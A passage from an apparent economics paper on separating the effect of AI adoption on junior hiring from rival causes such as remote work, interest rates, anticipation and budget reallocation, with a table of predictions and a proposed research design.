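If all companies make the same cuts, comparing affiliates cancels them out. If future adopters make larger cuts, the result depends on the timing. Suppose an affiliate's junior share is 40% two years before adoption, 39% the year before and 37% afterward, while the share at comparison affiliates stays constant. An event study that starts from the year before adoption measures a fall of 2 points and leaves out the earlier fall of 1 point. But if the company advertises for AI specialists and stops hiring juniors in the same month, a year before it gets the tools working, the study counts the whole fall as an effect of adoption.

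A company may also cut junior recruitment to pay for AI. Leaving graduate posts empty is cheaper and draws less attention than dismissing experienced staff, so much of the saving could come from junior posts even if AI can't do the work. Comparing adopters with non-adopters wouldn't remove this effect, because only adopters have AI spending to fund.

There is little direct evidence on such cuts. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies cut recruitment generally after their software reviews. The reviews also had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, so they don't simply coincide with budget cuts. But a company-wide AI program costs much more than a coding assistant and could still strain an affiliate's budget. Neither anticipation nor budget cuts explain why a company would add seniors, though a company could hire fewer juniors and more seniors as part of the same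 plan.

### How to tell AI from its rivals

These explanations make different predictions about when junior employment should fall and what else should happen:

| Cause | When junior employment should fall | What else researchers should see |
|---|---|---|
| AI does junior tasks | After each company starts using tools that can do them | The largest losses in the tasks those tools perform |
| Remote work | After the company goes remote, perhaps with a delay | Similar losses at remote companies without AI, and a recovery where staff return to the office |
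| Interest rates | After rates rise, at adopters and non-adopters alike | Slower senior hiring too, and a recovery when rates fall |
| Post-boom correction | After the boom, mostly where hiring had grown fastest | An end to the fall once staffing returns to its earlier path |
| Offshoring | When the company moves the work | More juniors at its affiliates or contractors elsewhere |
| Anticipation | Before the company has working AI tools | Renewed hiring if the tools disappoint |
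| Paying for AI | When spending on AI rises | Cuts in junior posts whose work AI can't do |

Interest rates change for all companies at once, but companies adopt AI in different years, so comparing employment before and after each company's own adoption helps separate the two effects. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this for American firms and still found that junior employment fell after adoption. This makes a single economy-wide shock in 2022 or 2023 a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out company-wide reorganizations that both introduce AI and reduce the number of juniors.

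The release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 provides a more precise date. Borri and colleagues found that non-senior job postings grew more slowly after the release at firms exposed to AI agents. Neither the pandemic boom nor the move to remote work explains why the slowdown followed that release. They also found that exposure to AI use in general no longer predicted weaker postings once they accounted for exposure to agents, which suggests that the type of AI matters. However, employers may have cut postings because of what they expected agents to do, and the timing is weaker evidence against that explanation than against remote work.

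Researchers could separate the effects of AI and remote work by sorting affiliates into four groups, based on whether they use AI and whether they offer remote work. They could then compare changes in the junior share with the change at office-based affiliates without AI. If the share falls by 2 points relative to that group at office-based affiliates with AI, but holds steady at remote affiliates without it, remote work is not the cause. If the figures are reversed, AI is not the cause. If the share falls by 1 point in each of these two groups and by 4 points at remote affiliates with AI, the two reinforce each other, perhaps because a manager who can't easily train a beginner from a distance is more willing to give the work to AI.
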